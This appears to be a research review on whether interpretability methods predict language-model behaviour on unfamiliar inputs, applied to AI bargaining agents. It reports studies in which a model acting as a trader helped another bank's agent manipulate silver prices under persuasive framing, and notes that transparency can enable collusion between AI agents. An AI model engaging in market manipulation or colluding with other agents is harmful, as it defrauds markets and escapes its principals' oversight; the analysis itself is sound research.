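In an invented example with ten runs for each check, the upper check gives the expected answer nine times and the lower check eight times, for a score of 17/20, or 0.85. On another lira prompt the model also answers "Yes", but the upper check gives the expected answer twice and the lower check nine times, for a score of 11/20, or 0.55. The upper check's value mostly failed to produce a "Yes" elsewhere, so the model's second answer probably came from something else. The method therefore ranks that answer as more likely to be wrong.

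When the answer is "No", exactly one check should be false, since a price can't be both below the lower limit and above the upper one. The researcher inserts each value into verified prompts with the answer "Yes" and sees which one changes the answer. The verified prompts have different prices, so averaging over them reduces the influence of any one prompt's details.

Value probing is an alternative that takes less compute and requires no insertions. The researcher trains a linear classifier on verified prompts to read a variable's value from the location DAS found. On a new prompt, the score is the probability that the classifier assigns to the most likely value. If the classifier assigns a 98% probability to the upper check being true, the researcher trusts the model's answer more than if it assigns 55%. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers for training, which is useful when errors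 are rare.

### Ten changes to five tasks

Huang and colleagues ran the main tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using PriceTag and four other tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the causal variable was the position of the right name. In naming a city's country, it was the country, and in multiple-choice exam questions from the benchmark MMLU, it was the position of the chosen option. In the last task, the model was instructed to pretend that it knew nothing about Harry Potter, and a user then asked which book a passage came from. The causal variable there was whether to refuse.

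The researchers changed the inputs in ways that lowered accuracy but left the task the same. They compared their methods with confidence scores and with probes trained on right and wrong answers to familiar prompts. The probes used activity from the last word of the prompt or from places that encode irrelevant details.

The measure is AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. For each change, the table lists the best of four confidence scores and the better of the two ordinary probes. This favours the baselines, because nobody would know in advance which version to use.

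| Task | Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | lira sign for dollar sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| PriceTag | typing errors | 96% → 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.875 |
| IOI | names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| IOI | reworded as a story and question | 98% → 71% | 0.650 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
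| Countries | Japanese template | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.939 |
| Countries | both solved examples from Suriname | 90% → 72% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU | "Alfa, Bravo" for "A, B" | 65% → 60% | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
| MMLU | misleading fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter | reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.772 |

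The paper's main results give the accuracy for Suriname as 78%, but a more detailed breakdown shows that this figure belongs to Panama.

Ordinary probes compete well with counterfactual simulation on familiar prompts. On PriceTag, the probe at the last word scored 0.955, against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the researchers replaced only the dollar sign, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.856. When they reworded the IOI prompts, the same kind of probe dropped from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Someone who compared these methods only on familiar prompts would often have chosen the less reliable one.

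The same pattern appears in the country task when the changed prompts are harder. Each prompt gave two solved examples from one country before asking about a city. With examples from Vietnam, accuracy barely fell, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation performed about equally well (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, the confidence score's performance fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. Perhaps the model sometimes copied "Suriname" from the examples with high confidence, even though its activity at the city's name still encoded the right country. Inserting that activity elsewhere would then produce the right country, and the mismatch would expose the error.

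### How large the advantage is

Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods, which seems to mean percentage points. Across the ten changes, counterfactual simulation averages 0.862, and the best single baseline, confidence in the first few words of the output, averages 0.723. Choosing the best baseline for each change, as in the table, would raise the baseline average to 0.798 and shrink the gap to about six points.

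Part of the gain comes from reading activity at the right location. A correctness probe trained where DAS had located the causal variable averages 0.781, against 0.714 for the probe at the last word. This supports the claim that causally relevant activity is a more robust guide. Value probing averages only 0.745, so knowing the right location does not make every method work well. Two of the eight wins are uncertain, because on the typing errors and the reworded Harry Potter question the lead is smaller than the method's standard deviation across three samples of the data.

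The advantage nearly disappears on MMLU, where the questions range from abstract algebra to international law. The only mechanism these questions are known to share handles the multiple-choice format. It turns the model's chosen option into an output letter but doesn't solve the problem itself, so the mechanism being checked can work perfectly even when the model gets the algebra wrong. On familiar MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation (0.785) does slightly worse than confidence (0.810).

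The method's other loss was on longer Harry Potter passages, where confidence in the words that gave the answer scored 0.931. On the reworded question, that confidence was no better than guessing, at 0.491. Of the five tasks, the Harry Potter task is the closest to testing a promise about how the model will behave, because a right answer requires following an instruction. The method's scores of 0.860 and 0.772 on this task are useful but well below its best results on names and countries.

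The researchers also tested models of other sizes on the country task, using only familiar prompts. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877, compared with 0.649 for confidence. They did not run counterfactual simulation on the 70-billion-parameter model because of the compute required. Each answer requires a separate run for every inserted value, and longer outputs increase the compute needed for each run.

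### Errors that the score can miss

A high score shows that the model's answer agrees with the variable it computed, but that variable can be wrong. Suppose the model incorrectly computes that a ₤10 item in the lira prompt is below an ₤8 limit, and answers "Yes". If it stores this result clearly, inserting the result into verified prompts will produce "Yes" every time, and the method will give the wrong answer the highest possible score.

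*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that judge whether a program is correct. It applies counterfactual simulation with 16 fixed examples and notes that successful swaps show control over the verdict but do not measure how well the verdict predicts correctness.

For IOI, Huang and colleagues allow the expected value to come from either the model's answer or the new sentence. Taking it from the sentence would expose a mistake that is clearly stored in the model, but it requires working out the right name first, and anyone who has that name can compare it with the model's answer. If the researchers took the value from the sentence, the near-perfect score on Chinese names is less useful in practice than it looks.

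The changes in these experiments were also mild. Huang and colleagues define a shift relative to the task's mechanism, so a good solution to the original prompts should still work on the changed ones. They kept only prompts on which fewer than 10% of outputs were invalid, and excluded those outputs from the scores. The experiments therefore don't cover cases where the model responds as if the task were of a different kind. The experiments also require an objectively correct answer, and a choice about how to divide money often doesn't have one.

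Another limitation is that half of the answers in the test sets were wrong. This proportion doesn't affect AUC-ROC, but it does affect how often a warning is correct. The model is right 96% of the time on longer Harry Potter passages, so 1,000 answers include about 40 errors. A threshold that flagged 80% of the errors and 20% of the right answers would flag 32 errors and 192 right answers, so only one warning in seven would be correct.

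Counterfactual simulation, like engagement, requires running the model on the new prompt, so on its own it can't guarantee how the model will behave in situations that have not yet arisen.

### GPT-2 small and "the keys"

One could also compare the model's internal activity on failed and successful prompts without first proposing a mechanism. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) did this for 300 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses the residual stream as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 24,576. Each feature has an automatically generated label.

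GPT-2 small succeeded on 239 prompts and failed on 61. The feature that best separated the two groups had an average activity of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, and its label referred to cryptographic keys. One of the eight objects used in the prompts was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with this object and on 19 of the other 255.

It would be tempting to conclude that the model confused house keys with encryption keys and that this disrupted the IOI circuit. The researchers tested this idea in three ways:

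- They removed the feature from the residual stream at every word of the 45 prompts. The number of right answers fell from three to two, when it should have risen if the feature caused the failures.
- They trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the 100 most discriminating features, and another from the raw residual stream. The AUC-ROC was 0.927 for the features and 0.929 for the raw activity, so the named features added no predictive power.
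- They generated new prompts with five random seeds, including the original one. The failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but the cryptographic feature ranked first only with the original seed.

The removal test covered one feature at one layer, so the failures could still depend on several features together or on an earlier layer. But predicting the failures hardly requires looking inside the network. The cryptographic feature alone predicted them with an AUC-ROC of 0.839, while a rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys" would score 0.838 on the same data, calculated from the counts above.

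The two papers also define failure differently. Wang and colleagues compared only the scores of the two names, a test that GPT-2 small almost always passed. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi count an answer as right only if the first word the model writes is the right name. "Gave the keys to" continues naturally with "the", as in "the keys to the house", so many of these failures may not involve the wrong name. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also attribute their list of objects to Wang and colleagues, but the drink is the only one of those objects in the original dataset.

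If this explanation is right, the IOI circuit, which only chooses between names, may still give the right name a higher score on these prompts while something else makes the model write a different word. Comparing the names' scores on the 42 failed prompts would show whether the circuit's part of the task had failed.

### Reading activity without intervening

A broader test also gives reason to doubt predictions made only by reading a model's internal activity. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour by language models, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading parameter names. An AI agent then edited the prompt, for instance by renaming the parameters, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred in 30 new responses.

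The researchers gave another agent (Claude Opus 4.8 in most experiments) the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools, including a sparse autoencoder, to read the internal activity of the model under study. None of the tools made predictions more accurate than those based on the transcript alone. This held for two models under study and for predictors from three model families.

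The tools' outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. In the coding example, one tool helped by revealing that the model had misunderstood the parameters. In other cases, the outputs lacked the relevant information or misled the agent.

These tools only read activity, whereas counterfactual simulation inserts it elsewhere and measures the effect. That difference could explain why only Huang and colleagues' method helped. However, Huang and colleagues also knew the task and had a mechanism to check, while Karvonen and colleagues studied thousands of behaviours with no mechanism specified in advance. Karvonen and colleagues' results are probably closer to what a buyer would face with an agent whose behaviour nobody has yet explained.

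### Predicting the rule before seeing new inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made predictions without needing the new input. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string marked "true" had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every string marked "false" had unequal numbers. A model could therefore classify the training data perfectly by either counting brackets or checking their nesting.

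The rules give different answers for "())(", which has two brackets of each kind but closes one before opening it. Using familiar strings, the researchers looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Models with such heads usually rejected the badly nested strings, which the researchers had not used to identify the heads. Knowing whether a model had these heads also made predictions more accurate than using only the model's size and training settings.

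Surprisingly, removing some of the heads that predicted the nesting rule made the model follow the rule more, so those heads had been working against it. The effects of ablation on familiar strings also correlated only weakly with its effects on unfamiliar ones. A component can therefore help predict how a model generalises without producing that behaviour.

This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that causally relevant activity is the best guide, because they compared answers within one model, whereas Li and colleagues compared many models trained on the same task. Someone must test many similar models on the unfamiliar strings before they can know that a certain kind of head predicts a certain rule. A buyer inspecting a single agent would rarely have those other models.

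On badly nested strings, some of the one-layer models also followed a rule that the researchers had not planned for, answering "true" if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" otherwise. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of those marked "false". Li and colleagues suggest that the rule comes from a circuit left over from early training, which the models suppress only on familiar inputs. If so, a behavioural test on familiar strings would not reveal the circuit that determines the models' answers on unfamiliar ones.

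## From the Dictator Game to other economic games

Huang and colleagues predicted a model's errors only on tasks with right answers, which most bargaining choices lack. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a choice with no right answer, namely how much money a model gives away. They found internal features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that affect this choice, then showed that changing those features also changes the model's choices in other economic games. This is the closest evidence on whether an internal explanation carries over from one bargaining situation to another, although it comes mostly from a model whose features the researchers were changing.

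### One changed word

In the Dictator Game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to an anonymous second player, who has no say. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing, so economists usually treat the amount given as a measure of altruism. People give about 28% on average, while Llama gave 46.4%.

Zhang and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ in a single word. One begins "You are a generous decision maker" and the other "You are a selfish decision maker". The model has to reply with only a whole number, and the researchers average its likely answers, weighted by probability. If it gave "50" a probability of 0.6, "40" a probability of 0.3 and "0" a probability of 0.1, the result would be $42. The average was 49.1% of the money with the generous prompt and 22.1% with the selfish one. Most of the contrast comes from the instruction to be selfish, since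 the generous prompt barely changes the model's default behavior.

The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to break the residual stream down into features. They scored each feature by how far the two prompts' internal states differ along its direction:

score = (state on generous prompt − state on selfish prompt) · feature's direction

They repeated this for eight more pairs of prompts with other amounts of money or slightly different wording, such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". A feature stayed on the list only if it scored highly in its layer for all nine pairs and always had the same sign. The top 2,048 of more than eight million features became the candidates.

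Zhang and colleagues sorted the candidate features by checking which other questions activate them. They found 328 that were relatively more active on problems that need several steps of reasoning, such as arithmetic word problems, and 327 that were relatively more active on quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. The researchers call these groups System 2 and System 1, after a distinction in psychology, but they don't claim that the model thinks in two corresponding ways.

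They tested each group by activation patching, replacing its activity on the generous prompt with its activity on the selfish prompt. Patching the reasoning features lowered average giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the quick-judgment features and 0.6 for an equally large random sample of the remaining candidates. The two prompts differ by 27 points, so the reasoning features account for a little over a third of the gap. Patching in the opposite direction raised giving by similar amounts.

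### Steering the model in other games

Patching needs a matched prompt to copy from. For games without one, Zhang and colleagues built a steering vector, a fixed change that they add to the residual stream:

new state = old state + α × sum of (change in each feature's activity × its direction)

The change in activity is the feature's activity on the generous prompt minus its activity on the selfish one, and the sum covers both classified groups of features. Setting α to 1 pushes the model towards generosity, and setting it to −1 pushes the model towards selfishness. The prompts for the new games contained no instruction to be generous or selfish.

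In the Trust Game, an investor sends part of $100 to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. Without steering, the model sent 16.4% of its money. It sent 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness.

In the Public Goods Game, four players start with $20 each. Every dollar paid into a common account gives each player 50 cents, so it costs the contributor 50 cents but benefits the group. Steering towards generosity raised contributions, and steering in the opposite direction lowered them.

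In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The push toward generosity raised the model's offers as proposer. It also raised the smallest offer the model would accept as responder, which may fit fairness better than generosity.

This last result suggests that the vector may simply push small numbers towards 50. That would produce the same pattern, because the model's answer in all these prompts is the amount it gives, offers, contributes, sends or demands, never the amount it keeps. Some of the features do promote the words "zero" and "0", and others promote "split" and "equal". The reasoning problems also contain much more arithmetic than the quick judgments, which may partly explain why the reasoning features had more effect.

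As a placebo test, Zhang and colleagues checked whether steering changes the model's numerical answers in general. They steered it on three puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem, and its answers hardly changed. This makes a crude effect on all numbers unlikely. But the puzzles have fixed answers (1, 5 and 7), so they don't rule out an effect on amounts the model is free to choose. Asking the model how much it would keep would be a better test, because steering towards generosity should then lower the number.

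Results from a different model provide some evidence that such vectors can affect more than numerical answers. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as volunteering and helping coworkers. Adding the vector raised the average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to as much as $55. It also made the model cooperate more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the answer is a word.

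Subtracting the vector was less reliable. A small subtraction made the model slightly more selfish, but a larger one increased its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games. A vector for forgiveness had the wrong effect in several games. After a betrayal in the Trust Game, the steered model wrote in a more forgiving way but sent less money, describing the smaller amount as a cautious step towards rebuilding trust. A researcher who judged the vector only by what the model wrote would have been wrong about whether it raised or lowered the amount sent.

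### Steering through a signal the model hardly uses

Even if Zhang and colleagues' features represent generosity, steering doesn't show that they explain the model's ordinary choices in the other games. Llama gives 46.4% in the Dictator Game but invests only 16.4% in the Trust Game. If the same features determined both choices, their normal activity should help account for the difference. Researchers could check by measuring the features in unsteered games, or by ablating them there and seeing whether the choice changes.

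Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, found a signal that can steer choices it otherwise barely influences. They tested four models on all 144 strategically distinct games in which two players have two actions each and strictly rank the four outcomes. For each game they calculated the payoff incentive, which is how much more the theoretically recommended action earns on average against an opponent who picks at random. Simple classifiers could detect from every model's internal activity whether this incentive was positive, even in games outside their training data.

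Two of the models were Qwen2.5 before and after instruction training, and they made the same choice 96.4% of the time. In the instruction-trained version, but not the base version, a stronger internal signal went with more frequent choice of the recommended action, even after the researchers controlled for the payoffs. Yet when the researchers strengthened the signal in the base version, its preference moved towards the better action in all nine tested games where each player has an action that is best whatever the other does. The fact that strengthening a signal shifts a model's preference is therefore poor evidence that the model normally relies on that signal.

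The steering was also more selective than in Zhang and colleagues' study. It had no reliable effect on either Qwen model in games where the players have to coordinate, and its effects on a Llama model were inconsistent. In the games where it worked, it changed the probabilities of the two actions, but its effect on newly generated choices was too uncertain to distinguish from that of a random push.

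Zhang and colleagues also don't identify a circuit. They list features that affect giving, but they don't trace the connections between them or test whether the features reproduce the model's choices when everything else is ablated. They acknowledge that the features may capture only part of the process and that they haven't worked out how the features interact.

### Cooperation that depends on the word "Cooperate"

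A change in wording can remove both a behaviour and the internal pattern that accompanies it. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. Each player scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player scores 5 and the other scores 0. A player therefore scores more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other player does.

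The researchers then changed the description in steps, first removing the name of the game, then rescaling the payoffs without changing the incentives, and finally replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The table gives the average cooperation rate of one of the two players when the models had to answer without reasoning first.

| Description | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
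|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, named | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, same payoffs | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| "Circle" and "Square" as well | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperate almost always as long as the action is called "Cooperate". The researchers looked inside Llama-3-8B by converting the residual stream after each layer into probabilities for the two actions. With the usual names, the probability of "Cooperate" jumps to about 95% near the end of the network, and the last layer then cuts it to below 40%. When the actions are called "Circle" and "Square" instead, there is no late jump.

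This internal pattern predicts the same model's behaviour poorly. Llama-3-8B's cooperation rate rose from 2% to 100% across the first three descriptions, while the pattern's surge and final drop hardly changed. Part of the mismatch may arise because the internal measurements used prompts with an invented history and without the usual chat formatting.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also report that the probability of cooperation after the last layer ranks three models in the same order as their behaviour when they reason step by step. Their own results contradict this. Llama-3-70B has the highest probability, 0.82, but when it reasons first its play is almost indistinguishable from constant mutual defection.

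That model cooperates in every round when it has to answer immediately, so reasoning reverses its choice. Reasoning can make other models less cooperative too. In Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o contributed in 96% of one-round Public Goods Games when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. Zhang and colleagues found and tested their features only on immediate answers, and nobody has checked whether the features matter as much when Llama reasons before it chooses.

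Llama-3-8B also has an internal direction that controls its choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos moved the probability of cooperation from 0% to 92.5% by setting the activity along that direction at one layer. They then added the same direction in three other games. It had a graded effect in only one, the Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together but either can safely catch a hare alone. In that game, the change that increases cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma made the model choose the hare, the less cooperative option, more often.

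The direction also depended on the prompts used to find it. When the researchers repeated the extraction on new Prisoner's Dilemma prompts, they got a nearly unrelated direction, and setting the activity along it had little effect on the choice.

### What models represent about a game and what they do

Other researchers have compared what models represent about an opponent or a board with how the models play. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) and *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) study models' beliefs about their opponents. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) studies small models trained by reinforcement learning to play Tic-Tac-Toe.

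| Study | Models | Games | Method | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobotka and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, gpt-oss 20B | Repeated two-action games, a form of poker, a hidden-identity word game | Linear probes and steering | Games, opponents' strategies, and two realistic framings |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Readings after each sentence of reasoning | Five fixed opponents, but no new game or framing |
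| Nagar and Tan | Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, Llama 3.2 1B | Tic-Tac-Toe | Sparse autoencoders and probes | Symbols, board format and impossible boards, but no new game |

In Sobotka and colleagues' two-action games, the opponent chose each action with a fixed probability that the model had to infer from earlier rounds. A probe of the model's internal activity estimated this probability quite accurately. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. The models thus contained useful information about their opponents that they mostly did not use when choosing actions.

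Steering confirmed that the link is weak. The researchers pushed the internal state towards a different belief and checked whether the model's choice moved towards the one it makes when that belief is true. The choice moved that way in around 70% of trials in the two-action games, where chance is 50%. In the word game the result was no better than chance, though the steering vector there was poorer.

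They also presented the two-action games as financial decisions and the word game as a search for a corporate spy. The probes were still generally more accurate than the estimates the models gave when asked. The pattern therefore recurs in a new framing, which is a weaker result than a single probe working in both framings.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues interrupted the model's written reasoning after each sentence and read off which type of opponent it had identified and whether it would defect. Reasoning raised the probability of the most profitable action from 27% to 83% against an opponent that always cooperates, but lowered it from 71% to 35% against one that copies the model's last move, because the model often misidentified this opponent as one that always defects. In 94.6% of the rounds against the copying opponent that ended with a wrong identification, the model had earlier identified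 it correctly.

Readings from the model's inner layers sometimes revealed ideas before the model wrote them down. In one round, "exploit" appeared in a reading 605 tokens before it appeared in the text. The researchers did not alter this internal activity, so they can't tell whether such ideas affect the model's choice. They did delete individual sentences from the written reasoning, and some deletions strongly changed what followed.

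Nagar and Tan's results show that a model can play a game well without a general grasp of it. Training raised the models' accuracy in choosing the best move from at most 8% to between 27% and 76%. In the model they examined most closely, training mainly organised internal activity by how far the game had progressed, which is visible in the prompt. Strategic facts, such as whether the player must block a line, remained much less prominent. When the researchers drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in words, the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44%.

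Probes could perfectly distinguish legal boards from boards that can't occur in a real game, although the model answered the impossible boards with ordinary moves. This is the most encouraging result for somebody inspecting a model, because the buyer who inspects an agent's weights might detect an unfamiliar situation in the same way, even when the agent's behaviour gives no sign of it. However, many impossible boards simply contain the wrong number of Xs and Os, and an unusual bargaining offer may be much harder to recognise.

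### When the other side chooses the framing

Behaviour in one kind of situation is also a weak guide to behaviour in another when the scenarios are realistic. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios with the structure of classic games, such as two countries deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. GPT-5.2 chose the action that was best for both sides in 59% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios but only 31% of the Stag Hunt ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 18% and 85%, so which of these two models was more cooperative depended on the game.

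Framing does not always matter much. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested it in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. The paper reports that describing the auction in terms of losses increased average underbidding by about 29%, and describing it in terms of gains reduced it by about 6%. The effects were inconsistent across four families of models.

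Framing effects were much larger when another party applied the framing throughout a long interaction. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026), Gemma 3 12B acted as a silver trader in a simulation based on a real price-fixing lawsuit. An agent for another bank asked it six times per episode to help move the price. The model traded as requested 5% of the time when the messages were neutrally worded, 25% when they stressed losses ("If it stays up here, we're both underwater"), and 33% when they also made the model responsible for the outcome. When they stressed gains instead, the rate was 10%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the rate with neutral wording.

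Most of this effect came from the conversation as a whole. Margolin returned to saved decisions and measured the probability that the model would trade as requested. It was 18.3% when both the earlier conversation and the latest request were neutral. Changing only the latest request raised it to between 25% and 30%, depending on the framing, while changing only the earlier conversation raised it to 41% on average. Testing the framings only on isolated requests would have missed much of the danger.

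Margolin also asked the model at each saved decision whether the request was market manipulation. Framing reduced the probability of "yes" from 27% to between 12% and 15%. But this probability was almost the same for decisions where the model had complied (16.2%) and where it had not (15.7%), so it did not help predict the trade.

The internal experiments suggest why tests on single decisions can mislead. In one, Margolin recorded how a message blaming the model changed its internal state, then injected that change while the model read neutral words. At one saved decision, the model sold as requested in six or seven of ten replies, up from one in ten without the injection. Over whole episodes with the injection, it complied with only 13% of requests, compared with 33% when it read the actual message, though there were only five such episodes.

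Injecting the states produced by other texts about loss and blame had opposite effects over the two timescales. At single decisions, this raised the probability that the model would comply by at least 22 percentage points. When Margolin injected the states throughout whole episodes, the model refused all 60 requests and described them as collusion, manipulation or a crime.

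## What a tested circuit shows about an unfamiliar bargaining situation

Zhang and colleagues showed that features found in the Dictator Game can shift a model's choices in other games. A buyer who relies on a circuit needs a stronger conclusion. Suppose an agent's owner has committed it to refusing any split that gives it less than 40 of 100. The buyer inspects the weights, finds a circuit that accounts for the agent's refusals in every tested bargain, and infers that the agent will also refuse in an untested situation. The inference depends on four premises, and earlier cases give some reason to doubt each.

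1. The new situation will engage the circuit. De Varda and colleagues found that models almost always got a sum in words wrong when it did not engage their circuit for sums in digits, and sometimes got it wrong when it did.
2. The circuit will compute the same thing there. Rai and colleagues found circuits that fail on another wording of the same task, and Franco and colleagues found an attention head that locates a name through different signals depending on the order of the names.
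3. Nothing outside the circuit will change the choice. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found ordinary-looking sentences on which the circuit and the full model prefer different names, perhaps because of components that are dormant on most prompts.
4. Nobody will retrain the agent. Yao and colleagues saw the main head of a grammar circuit change during training while the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

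If a premise fails, the agent may still keep its commitment in some other way. Circuits that look different can also do the same job, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* showed for rare and common words. But with a failed premise, the circuit no longer gives the buyer a reason for confidence. Confidence also falls because the argument needs all four premises. If each has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

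### The power to bind oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why a negotiator might want to give up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Both gain from a sale at any price in between, so neither can easily convince the other that they won't concede. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Paying $16,001 would now cost the buyer $21,001 in total, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who knows this does best to accept $16,000.

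The bet achieves nothing if the seller can't see it. Schelling therefore gives the example of a bargaining agent whose instructions are hard to change and visible to the other side. An AI agent with inspectable weights might serve the same purpose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could act as commitment devices that carry out complex conditional policies, and warns that the same ability could enable extortion and brinkmanship. However, an agent's weights don't state its limits in words as a written mandate does, so the buyer needs the circuit to show the seller those limits.

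Schelling also noticed that the seller can look for the third party and pay them to cancel the bet. An AI agent's owner can similarly undo a commitment by retraining or replacing the agent. This is the easiest of the four problems to solve, because the buyer can keep a copy of the inspected weights and compare it with the file running during the bargain, which requires no understanding of the network.

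### Agents that read each other's code

Comparing files can be used to decide whether to cooperate, as well as to detect retraining. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined two players who each submit a computer program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each program can read the other's text, so a player could submit one that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

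With the same payoffs as in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The ordinary one-round game has no cooperative equilibrium.

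Tennenholtz extended the result to other games. The players can sustain any outcome they could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. The program plays its part in that outcome if all the texts match. If one player's text differs, the others play the strategies that hold that player to that minimum. The punishment never happens when everyone submits the same program, but anyone can read it in the code.

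An exact comparison is fragile because one extra space in the text leads to defection. Later work replaced it with proofs about what the other program will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach and counts model weights among the possible "programs". A standard example is DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

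Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof that the other will find a proof. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, which says, roughly, that if a proof system can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, then it can prove the statement itself. Here, if there were a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists.

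If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, a successful search for a proof shows for certain what the opponent will do. No number of tests on a circuit can do that. De Varda and colleagues write that formal guarantees for language models would require knowing what procedure a circuit's units carry out, and that researchers are far from knowing this.

Even complete access to a program doesn't make its behaviour obvious. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) shows that two designs can produce the opposite of the expected outcome, even when each has full access to the other's procedures. What DupocBot does against a related program, CupodBot, was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it. The programs in this literature can be only a few lines long, while the agents a buyer would inspect have billions of weights.

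Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, in which a program receives only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They consider this a possible danger, because the cooperation in their model represents collusion between AI agents. A buyer with a tested circuit has partial transparency at best. Many networks could contain that circuit and refuse the same tested offers, yet respond differently to an untested offer.

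### Threats that nobody has to carry out

The commitment to refuse less than 40 is a threat. If the buyer offers 30 and the agent refuses, both get nothing, so carrying out the threat costs the agent 30. Schelling points out that a threat works by being believed, and that if it works, nobody has to carry it out. Buyers who believe this one will offer at least 40, and the agent will accept.

The agent's record will therefore contain few refusals, and fewer still the better the threat works. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a blog post about a later book by Schelling, notes that someone whose promise succeeds then has to carry it out. Partners can therefore see directly from a series of kept promises that the agent follows through, whereas successful threats show mainly that people believed them.

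Suppose an agent has a record of 1,000 bargains, but only ten included an offer below 40, and it refused all ten. Only those ten test its threat to refuse such low offers. An agent that accepted a quarter of them would still have about a 6% chance of refusing ten in a row, so the record is weak evidence that the agent reliably carries out its threat.

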